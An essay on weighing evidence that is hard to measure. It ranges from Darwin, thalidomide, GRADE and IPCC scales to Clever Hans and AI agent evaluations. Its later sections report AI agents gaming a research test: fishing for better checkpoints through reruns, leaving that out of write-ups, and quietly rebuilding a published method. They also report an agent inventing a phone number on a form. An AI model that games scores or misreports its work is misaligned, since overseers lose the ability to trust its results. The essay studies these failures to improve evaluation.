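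Precise tests of common descent came much later. In 1982 David Penny and colleagues built family trees for 11 species from each of five proteins. More than 34 million trees are possible for 11 species, but the five proteins gave very similar ones, as common ancestry predicts.

If the strict rule requires a number that sums up the evidence, biologists following it would have had to reject common descent for about a century. Darwin met the rule in 1859 if it requires only evidence that others can check, because he named the species, the places and in many cases the people who had reported the facts.

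### Michell and the quantitative imperative

Many psychologists adopted something like Thomson's view, hoping to make their subject as rigorous as physics. The psychologist Joel Michell calls this view the quantitative imperative, the belief that people do not really know what they are talking about until they can measure it. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he repeated an earlier charge that quantitative psychology suffers from "methodological thought disorder".

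Michell argues that psychologists assign numbers to abilities and traits without seriously testing whether those things are quantities. Length is clearly a quantity, because two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of their lengths. It is much less clear that the difference in intelligence between IQs of 100 and 110 equals the difference between 120 and 130. Psychologists could overlook this problem because S. S. Stevens defined measurement very broadly, as any assignment of numerals according to rules. If "metric" is defined that broadly, almost anyone can comply with the strict rule by inventing a scoring system.

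Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that psychologists do test the assumption, though indirectly. The statistical models behind many exams predict how often people of a given ability will answer each question correctly. In the simplest of these models, if one question is harder than another for weak students, it must also be harder for strong students. Researchers can check such predictions, and if they fail badly, a single scale of ability is probably the wrong description.

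The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a closely related model, so the same criticism and reply apply to it. Its wrong predictions for Claude and Gemini models on image questions are a failure of this kind, but accurate predictions would not have proved that its scale has equal units.

The best defence of the quantitative imperative is that trying to measure something exposes vague ideas about it. People once used "heat" to mean both temperature and the amount of heat. In the 18th century the chemist Joseph Black noticed that a thermometer in melting ice stays at the same reading while the ice continues to absorb heat. Chemists then had to separate the two, which is hard to do by touch alone. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* makes a similar case for psychology, attributing part of the field's slow progress to its neglect of how observable results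 relate to the hidden quantities behind them.

Black learned something from the attempt because he already had a rough concept to investigate. If he had refused to discuss heat until he could measure it, he would have had no reason to put a thermometer in the ice. Some concepts may also stay too varied to measure with one number. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt give poverty and the quality of PhD programmes as examples, and suggest using several measures, chosen according to the purpose. "General intelligence" in machines may be another such concept.

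### When judgement fails

The histories of temperature, atoms and evolution are all success stories, so we cannot use them to estimate how often claims without measurements turn out to be true. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of other researchers said they saw the effect. Blondlot even reported wavelengths, based on where the light seemed to brighten after the rays passed through a prism. The American physicist Robert Wood visited in 1904 and secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observers kept reporting the same positions.

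Publishing numbers did not keep Blondlot's colleagues from error, because the numbers came from observers who judged by eye and knew what they expected to see. Wood exposed the mistake with a test whose result the observers could not anticipate. Regnault, using thermometers, and Darwin, studying islands, had also tested ideas in ways that could have counted against them. Medicine and climate science now have formal rules for judging evidence of this kind.

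Some claims need numbers from the start. A thermoscope, which is a thermometer without a scale, can show that one bath is hotter than another, and experts who compare two AI systems without knowing which is which can establish that one writes better proofs. Neither method can establish that a rate of change has doubled, because that requires a scale with equal units. Someone who claims that AI progress has doubled in speed should therefore state a metric, while someone who reports that an agent has done a new kind of job mainly needs to give enough detail for others to check.

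## How medicine, climate science and animal research treat evidence that is hard to quantify

Doctors, climate scientists and people who study animal behaviour often have to judge a claim before anyone has good numbers for it. Researchers in these fields grade weak evidence, expect whoever reports it to document it, and limit what anyone may conclude from it, but they don't reject such claims as a general rule. In medicine and animal research, these habits partly reflect serious mistakes, some made by people who had excellent numbers.

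### A letter about thalidomide

In December 1961, the medical journal *The Lancet* printed a five-sentence letter from an obstetrician in Sydney. The letter, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (McBride, 1961), reported that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy had several severe ones. Doctors prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness. McBride described the malformed bones and asked whether readers had seen anything similar.

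He gave a percentage but not the number of births, the doses or the stage of pregnancy at which the women had taken the drug. The number of births matters because 20% could mean one affected baby in five or three in 15. If the normal rate is 1.5%, chance alone would produce at least one case in five births about 7% of the time, but at least three cases in 15 births only about 0.13% of the time.

Doctors could take the letter seriously without that number because the defect was so rare. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* explains that babies were being born without limbs, which was almost unheard of. A small rise in a common complaint would have needed careful counting.

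Other evidence soon supported McBride. In Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with the limb defect had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany, where the drug was not on sale, had none. Lenz also worked out in which weeks of pregnancy taking the drug was most dangerous.

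McBride had noticed the pattern in April and soon persuaded his hospital to stop using the drug. That decision was based on weaker evidence than the letter, but it was sensible because the hospital gave up only a remedy for nausea and sleeplessness. The drug's British seller withdrew it two weeks before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused the withdrawal, though McBride's earlier warnings to the company may have contributed.

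McBride's later career shows why one success is not enough reason to trust an observer. He claimed that another drug, Debendox, caused birth defects, and the medical authorities struck him off the register for a time over accusations of fraud. UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) refers to his falsification of data and notes that later research found no such effect.

After thalidomide, governments set up systems to collect doctors' suspicions about drugs already on sale. Under Britain's Yellow Card scheme, a doctor can report a possible side effect without proving that the drug caused it, and the regulator then looks for patterns across the reports.

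### What a case report can show

A case report is a doctor's account of a single patient, and a case series describes several. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) argues that such accounts are highly sensitive (good at picking up something new) but less specific (they also raise false alarms). Randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, are better for settling whether a treatment works, but researchers can't design one to look for a side effect that nobody has thought of.

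The best figure Vandenbroucke could find for the accuracy of such reports came from a 1982 review of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects. After further investigation, 35 of them (74%) proved "clearly correct", a record he calls "amazingly good". But the sample was small and included only reports that doctors had thought worth writing up, and he found no study that had repeated the review.

Case reports are most reliable for large effects. Vandenbroucke describes a "rule of four" from research on workplace hazards, by which one doctor or agency will usually spot a hazard only after seeing at least four cases in a short time, and only if exposure makes the disease at least four times as likely. If a drug raises the risk of a common illness by a fifth, individual doctors will probably never notice, so the absence of case reports is weak evidence against small effects.

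A collection of cases can also count against a claim if it is smaller than we would expect if the claim were true. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich described a pregnant woman with aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, and for over a century doctors listed pregnancy as a possible cause. Vandenbroucke and his colleagues then pointed out that few further cases had appeared, given how many women had been pregnant since 1888. Several patients had also not improved when the pregnancy ended, and had not relapsed in the next one.

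A single case is limited evidence even when it is well documented. A 2026 review, *Evidence for the Efficacy and Safety of Tigecycline*, looked for evidence on using the antibiotic to treat pneumonia in premature babies on ventilators and found two case reports. One met all eight points on a standard checklist, but the reviewers still rated it at high risk of bias as evidence that the drug works, because it had no comparison patient and doctors seldom publish their failures. They kept both reports in the review and said that neither could support an estimate of the drug's effectiveness.

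### When an effect is large enough to need no trial

A child arrived at a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The nurse suggested the "mother's kiss": someone blocks the clear nostril while the mother blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues use this case to explain why some treatments need no randomised trial. They compare the effect (the signal) with what would have happened anyway (the noise):

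rate ratio = rate of improvement with treatment / rate of improvement without it

If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 ten-second periods before coming out in the first one after treatment. Glasziou and colleagues count half an improvement in those 720 periods to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio of the improvement rate after treatment to the rate before it is then 1 / (0.5/720), or 1,440. They use the same method for a birthmark that has not changed for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment. One improvement in three months, compared with half an improvement in 120 months, gives a ratio of 80.

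Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is very probably real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 1%. The threshold comes from simulations of confounding, in which some other difference between treated and untreated patients produces the apparent effect. Confounding usually has to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio above 5 to 10. They call this a rule of thumb and accept that the choice will always involve judgement. They also looked for more cases before recommending the mother's kiss, and found a series in which it had worked for 15 of 19 children.

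The method depends on knowing what would have happened without treatment. A stuck bead stays stuck, but migraines come and go, so a patient who feels better after taking a pill may have been about to recover anyway. Doctors usually need a randomised trial for migraine or asthma. They also need one to compare two treatments that both work. An operation for severe heartburn cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, which leaves no real doubt that it does something but doesn't show whether it is better than drugs.

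AI capability claims differ in the same way. A system that completes a task no earlier system could do resembles the bead, provided it had no undisclosed help. A programmer's impression of getting 20% more done this week is closer to the migraine, because output varies that much from week to week without AI.

Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* (2023) that a control group adds nothing when untreated patients are almost certain to die soon. One of the three works for ZOLL, which makes defibrillators to treat such patients. The argument is sound, but companies that sell treatments have an interest in deciding which outcomes count as certain.

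### How GRADE raises and lowers confidence

Most medical evidence is stronger than a hunch but less conclusive than seeing a treatment work immediately. Panels that write treatment guidelines often sort it with GRADE, a system that rates confidence in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which patients or their doctors chose the treatment, starts at low.

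Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were prone to bias, contradict one another or are too small to give a precise answer. They also lower it if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished, or if the patients or outcomes differ from those the panel cares about. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. They can also raise it for a large effect, roughly by one level if the risk doubles or halves and by two if it changes fivefold, as long as the studies have no other serious faults.

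Those thresholds are much lower than the 10 that Glasziou and colleagues propose, because meeting them only raises confidence by one step in GRADE, while they are asking whether a trial is necessary at all. Hormone replacement therapy shows why caution is needed. Observational studies had suggested that it roughly halved the risk of heart disease, but trials did not confirm the benefit. Women who chose the therapy tended to be healthier to begin with.

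Reviewers can still use a study with a low rating. *A protocol for a systematic review of non-randomised evaluations of strategies* explains how its team would treat weak studies of strategies for recruiting patients to trials. If the results looked encouraging but the methods did not justify a higher GRADE rating, the team would recommend testing those strategies in a randomised trial. If the studies were consistently poor and showed no trend, it would advise researchers to stop doing such studies.

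### Drugs that improved the measurement and killed patients

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. They were treating the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case survival.

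The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, and gave them either that drug or a placebo. In 1991 Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for 1,498 patients who had taken encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

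The count of extra heartbeats was objective and accurate, the method was standard, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But doctors had wrongly assumed that because patients with fewer extra beats lived longer, suppressing the beats would help patients live longer. GRADE reviewers now lower their rating of the evidence when a study measures only a surrogate, such as extra heartbeats, instead of the outcome of interest, such as survival.

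A benchmark score is also a surrogate when a buyer wants a model that does useful work. Better models may score higher for years, but a higher score can stop indicating a better model once developers start training for the benchmark.

### Two scales for climate findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has to report on things that scientists cannot yet measure or model well, such as how fast an ice sheet might collapse. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the report's writers two scales for saying how sure they are.

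Confidence is a judgement in words, from "very low" to "very high". Authors base it on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and on how far that evidence and the experts agree. Likelihood, unlike confidence, is a probability, and each term has a fixed range: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and authors may not use it to mean that they don't know.

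How much the authors know about a quantity determines what they may report:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | The amount of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| Whether it is rising or falling, but not by how much | Confidence, where possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible, and the assumptions behind the estimate |
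| A range | A likelihood for the range, where possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

An author with no number can therefore still report a finding, rated for example as "limited evidence, medium agreement", but must explain what drives the process and what to watch for. Every finding also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and how the authors weighed it. Of the IPCC's practices, this is the closest to the strict rule's requirement for a method. The IPCC does not require a metric in the same way, and a likelihood may come from expert judgement.

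Sea level projections show how the scales work together. In its 2021 report on physical science, the IPCC gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern. This possible rise qualifies because a city planning a sea wall would want to know about it, even though nobody can say how probable it is.

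Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest in their guidance that all authors write down their own estimates before any discussion.

*Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the scales' terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. Confidence ratings are also hard to check afterwards because "high confidence" implies no particular success rate, whereas forecasts made at "90%" should be right about 90 times in a hundred.

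### Clever Hans and the missing control

In the 1880s the biologist George Romanes collected stories about clever animals from books and letters. When choosing them, he wanted a named witness and looked for similar reports from independent observers. But the witnesses often recorded what they thought the animal was thinking, and two observers can easily make the same mistake.

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan responded in 1894 with the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which is that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it first lift the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then take nearly three weeks to learn to do so smoothly. Visitors who saw only the finished trick could not know this, and might have thought the dog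 understood latches.

Morgan's canon allowed anecdotes. As the psychologist Gordon Burghardt has pointed out, Morgan's own books are full of them, and Morgan wanted more careful ones, with experiments to settle the important questions.

The best-known experiment of this kind tested Hans, a horse in Berlin that Wilhelm von Osten had taught to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to read and do arithmetic. He also answered strangers when von Osten was absent, which made trickery unlikely. A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test him. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of Pfungst's experiments compared questions whose answers the examiner knew with questions whose answers the examiner didn't know. For example, an examiner could hold up a number card without looking at it. In other tests, Pfungst used blinkers to stop Hans from seeing the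 questioner.

Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives a success rate of 89% when von Osten knew the answer and Hans could see him, and 6% when von Osten did not know the answer. Other accounts give the same two figures for the tests with blinkers. Hans failed both when von Osten did not know the answer and when blinkers kept the horse from seeing him. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they made tiny movements of the head and body as the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw these movements, which von Osten did not know he was making. Pfungst later took the horse's place in a laboratory, tapping out answers while other people thought of numbers, and could read the same movements in most of those people.

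The public demonstrations were repeatable, and anyone could have counted the correct answers. But a horse that could add and a horse that could read people would have behaved the same way in them. Pfungst distinguished between the two by keeping the answer from the questioner.

### Stories of deceitful baboons

Many people who study primates had seen an animal appear to deceive another, but only once or twice each, and they were reluctant to publish it. In one case, a baboon running from an attacker suddenly stopped and stared at the horizon as if it had seen a predator. There was none, but the attacker stopped to look too and never resumed the chase. To gather such observations, Whiten and Byrne (1988) sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists for *Tactical deception in primates*.

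They asked for cases in which an animal used a normal act in an unusual context, so that a familiar animal was likely to misread it, to the first animal's advantage. They kept as candidates all 75 records they received, including doubtful ones, and added a few from the literature. They left out cases in which captive animals deceived another species. They also noted which colleagues had seen no deception.

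Whiten and Byrne then asked separately of each record whether one animal had misled another, whether it had done so by accident, and whether it had any idea of what the other animal could see or believe. In one record, a female baboon spent 20 minutes edging two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. The dominant male could see her back from where he sat, but not her hands or the young male. She had adjusted her position to his view rather than her own, so Whiten and Byrne counted this as evidence that she was taking account of what he could see. They judged most of the other records to be good evidence of deception but unclear about what the deceiver understood.

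They did not think a single observation could settle such a question, because it might be a coincidence and because details, such as exactly where each animal was looking, are hard to record. The journal printed replies from other researchers, some scathing.

Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, called anecdotal data "not acceptable in behavioral science". The fleeing baboon might have seen something that the observer missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator. Whiten and Byrne answered that an experimenter can also miss an important variable, so the argument would rule out far more than anecdotes. Thomas is right about any one incident, but a missed predator is a poor explanation for a trick seen repeatedly. Over 27 years, one contributor had watched more than 50 times as a Japanese macaque diverted an approaching rival by attacking a bystander.

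The psychologist Irwin Bernstein raised the problem of selective reporting, which repetition doesn't solve. If researchers asked the public for dreams that came true, they would get plenty of replies, but nobody would write in about the dreams that didn't. Whiten and Byrne had proposed finding out how often an animal does the same thing when it isn't deceiving anyone. If a female grooms a particular male in one minute out of 1,000, they reasoned, the probability that she happened to groom him at a convenient moment is 1 in 1,000. But if observers together watch 5,000 convenient moments and report only the successes, they should expect about five such coincidences. Readers need to know how many moments the observers watched to interpret the reports.

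The philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepted that the animals might well be acting on purpose but doubted that they were thinking about one another's minds. A baboon that hides behind a rock may understand only that solid objects block a line of sight. This argument applies Morgan's canon again, but it does not dispute that the deception occurred.

Whiten and Byrne revised their definition and drew up ten questions for future contributors, including how often the animal had used the tactic, whether it could have learned it by trial and error, and how many hours the observer had spent watching the species. By 1992 they had a much larger catalogue, which *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* used to compare groups of primates, after adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their relatives had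 none. The adjustment can't correct for the possibility, which Whiten and Byrne had raised themselves, that people who choose to study chimpanzees are more alert to cleverness. But the comparison would have been impossible without the anecdotes.

### How AI differs from drugs, climate and baboons

Commercial motive is a bigger problem for AI claims than for most of these examples. McBride had prescribed thalidomide freely after its maker's representative convinced him of its value, so his letter called his own earlier practice into question. Primatologists had no product to sell, though they had reputations to consider. Many striking reports about AI come from the company that sells the system, so the finding that 74% of side-effect reports were correct can't be used to estimate how many AI success stories are correct. Drug companies have the same motive, but in most countries they must satisfy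 a regulator before they can sell a drug.

AI systems also change much faster. Flecainide is the same molecule from one year to the next, so a trial that takes several years still applies to the drug on sale at the end. The IPCC can work slowly for a similar reason. Experts reviewed the first draft of its next report on physical science from August to October 2026, in the first of several review stages (IPCC, 2026). If a panel took as long to grade evidence about an AI model, few people would probably still be using that model by the time it finished. Later models could usually still do what that model did, but they might also succeed where it had failed.

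In one respect, AI researchers have less excuse than primatologists for relying on anecdotes. Primatologists can't ask a baboon to repeat a trick, but anyone with access to a model can often run a task again, change the wording or remove a hint, and count both failures and successes. Repeating a short task may cost a few cents. Repetition becomes expensive only when a single attempt takes days or needs a person to supervise it.

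## What a single demonstration can establish

When an attempt takes a week or costs thousands of dollars, evaluators may make only one. If it succeeds, they know that the system did the task once. That is weak evidence that the system could do the task again, and weaker evidence that it could do most tasks of the same kind, though people often draw these conclusions from a single success.

### How much one success supports

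If a system succeeds in its only attempt, we can conclude only that its true success rate is at least 5%, at the conventional 95% confidence level (one-sided). A system with a lower rate would succeed in a single attempt less than one time in 20. If all of *k* attempts succeed, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/*k*).

| Successes | Attempts | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
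| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% |

A video of a success looks the same whether the system needed one try or 50. Even a system that succeeds on only 2% of tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

These limits use only the count. Someone who has read the logs and seen the agent recover from several errors may reasonably put the success rate well above 5%. Repeated success on one task is also weak evidence about other tasks. An agent that published the same simple app 29 times in a row might still fail with an app that takes payments.

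The number of attempts matters a great deal when the test is erratic. Some developers have tried to show that AI can do research by submitting its papers to conferences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many papers cheaply and announce only the acceptances. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. If a weak paper has, say, a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The developers of one system, AI Scientist-v2, did report how many papers they submitted. They sent three to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

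### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a few long trials can provide evidence that benchmarks miss. They use five dimensions to decide whether a trial is an open-world evaluation:

- whether it takes place in a real setting, with live users or services
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks
- whether there are few enough tasks to examine each one closely
- whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested
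- whether evaluators judge mainly by reading the logs

A trial doesn't have to meet all five criteria. Kapoor and colleagues include Claude Plays Pokemon, even though Anthropic had the model play a video game in a closed environment, because it was one long task that people judged by watching what the model did.

Benchmarks can overstate ability because a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also used for training. Benchmarks also leave out much of the ambiguity of real work. They can understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. A person can step in to solve the CAPTCHA in a single long trial, but not in hundreds of short ones. Few evaluators can afford to spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks, so benchmarks tend to test agents on small budgets. An average over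 many tasks also doesn't show the most an agent can do under good conditions.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that open-world evaluations have serious limits. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and two groups that try similar tasks may get results they can't compare. Experts must spend a lot of time judging the work, and because logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, they will miss things. The internet also changes, so an agent that attempts the same task next year may find the solution described online. A person who helps an agent past an obstacle may also supply part of the ability that the trial was supposed to test.

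### An app for the App Store

The iPhone trial shows how evaluators can deal with some of these problems. Kapoor and colleagues asked for a simple app because they wanted to test how the agent handled Apple's certificates, forms and review process more than its coding. They gave the agent a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. They also ran two rehearsals, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

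In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the five human interventions either to a crash of the OpenClaw software or to Apple's rules, which require a person for steps such as approving the final release. The agent caused the other one when it could not find the Apple account login details it had been given and asked for help. It then found a stored key and carried on. As Kapoor and colleagues describe them, none of the five involved writing code or filling in forms. Even if we also blame the agent for the crash, it did nearly all the work.

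The run cost roughly $1,000, but only $25 of that paid for developing and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without prompting, it delegated the checks to other agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Anyone planning to publish many apps this way would want to know the $25 figure, since less frequent checking could remove most of the other $975.

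The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, a fault that was not visible in the outcome. The number came from a range reserved for fiction. The agent had asked for help with the login details but didn't ask for a phone number, and nobody noticed until later. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number.

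Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection. The trial is good evidence that an agent could get a simple app into the store with little help, but poor evidence that it could do the same with a more complicated app.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for future trials. Before a trial, evaluators should state which ability they are testing and what would follow from a success, and they should rehearse the trial. During the run, they should use software to watch for unexpected behaviour, and record when, why and how people step in. Afterwards, they should analyse and publish the logs, and report the cost.

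### One compiler, opposite verdicts

The advice to state the ability in advance comes partly from an argument about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler from scratch for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it also passed a large fraction of standard test suites, but the agents struggled with complex optimisations and subtle violations of C's rules.

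Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days because they were comparing the compiler with what earlier agents could do. Critics, who were comparing it with professional software, saw something well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The two groups could reach these judgments while agreeing on every fact about the compiler. It is strong evidence that agents can build a large, working program when the task is well specified, but much weaker evidence that they can build one that other engineers would want to maintain.

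Another metric could have settled this argument only if people had first agreed on what they were trying to find out. In a similar project at the software company Cursor, hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in a week. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for public use, which no one could have inferred from the line count.

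### Research judged by the authors of the original papers

Quality is even harder to specify in research, where part of the job is deciding which results are worth having. Kirgis and colleagues took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to write a paper on each. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so already knew the questions well, reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent couldn't look up the answers because they weren't yet public.

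One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being given data that no longer resemble its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the data paper got 1.

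The agents did the engineering well. They fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents responded poorly when they ran into difficulties with those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to detecting changed data and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had 110 hours left, but it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had been looking for did not exist. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When AI reviewers criticised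 the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But other evidence supports the low marks. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts also never recommended accepting one, though it might have rejected good papers too.

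Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence is that the logs show the same mistakes in both projects, including giving up early on promising ideas. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. It made many of the same mistakes, although it found a real dataset and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The failures were therefore probably not specific to one model or scaffold. They may not apply to stronger models, and six days is much less than the months that the human authors spent.

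### Inventions scored against a human method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI also tested whether agents could do original research, but chose a problem with a numerical result. Agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, and Epoch compared their methods with one that people had recently published.

The human method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a model practises coding or mathematics, it usually gets a single score for each attempt, which doesn't tell it where it went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a more detailed training signal. Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement each agent achieved:

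share of human gain = (agent's method − baseline) / (human method − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, but it slowed training, and part of the improvement came from outside the task's rules. Owen and Bye corrected for both and arrived at 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

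Both agents had also reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Suppose that identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. If the human method gains 5 points, an agent whose method does nothing will appear to achieve 30% of that gain by reporting only its best run. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

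Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning this. But no model matched the original result, so the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

### What the reviewers and the scores revealed

Epoch's figure of 15% is a baseline for future models. If a later agent reaches 60% on an equally unfamiliar problem, readers will know that agents have improved at this kind of work. The paper reviewers' marks of 2 and 1 are much less useful for measuring change, because other reviewers might use the scale differently. But readers can use the reviewers' comments and the logs to find out what went wrong, which they can't do with a percentage.

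The percentage also depended on judgement, because someone at Epoch had to read the agents' records, notice the reruns and decide which gains broke the rules. An automatic grader that accepted each agent's best run would have overstated the agents' success.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to disguise weak results, and GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch's test, the same model inflated its score. It may also have behaved differently because Epoch gave it a number to raise, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a critical reader. This is only a guess, since the tasks and scaffolds differed too.

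Agents can do far better when the goal is to improve a number and known techniques are enough to do it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 81.7% of the gap. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. This result is compatible with Fable 5's failure in Epoch's test, because Epoch was looking for an invention.

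Anthropic reports that a team of AI agents outperformed two researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. This shows that agents can make large gains on a real research problem when they can check their progress automatically. It doesn't show that one agent is better than one researcher, because the agents worked a total of 800 hours.

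In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on office tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. The index can correctly rank those two first without showing whether either is good enough for a particular job.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some demonstrations need no performance metric. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, is that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected count. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every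 year and almost all are wrong.

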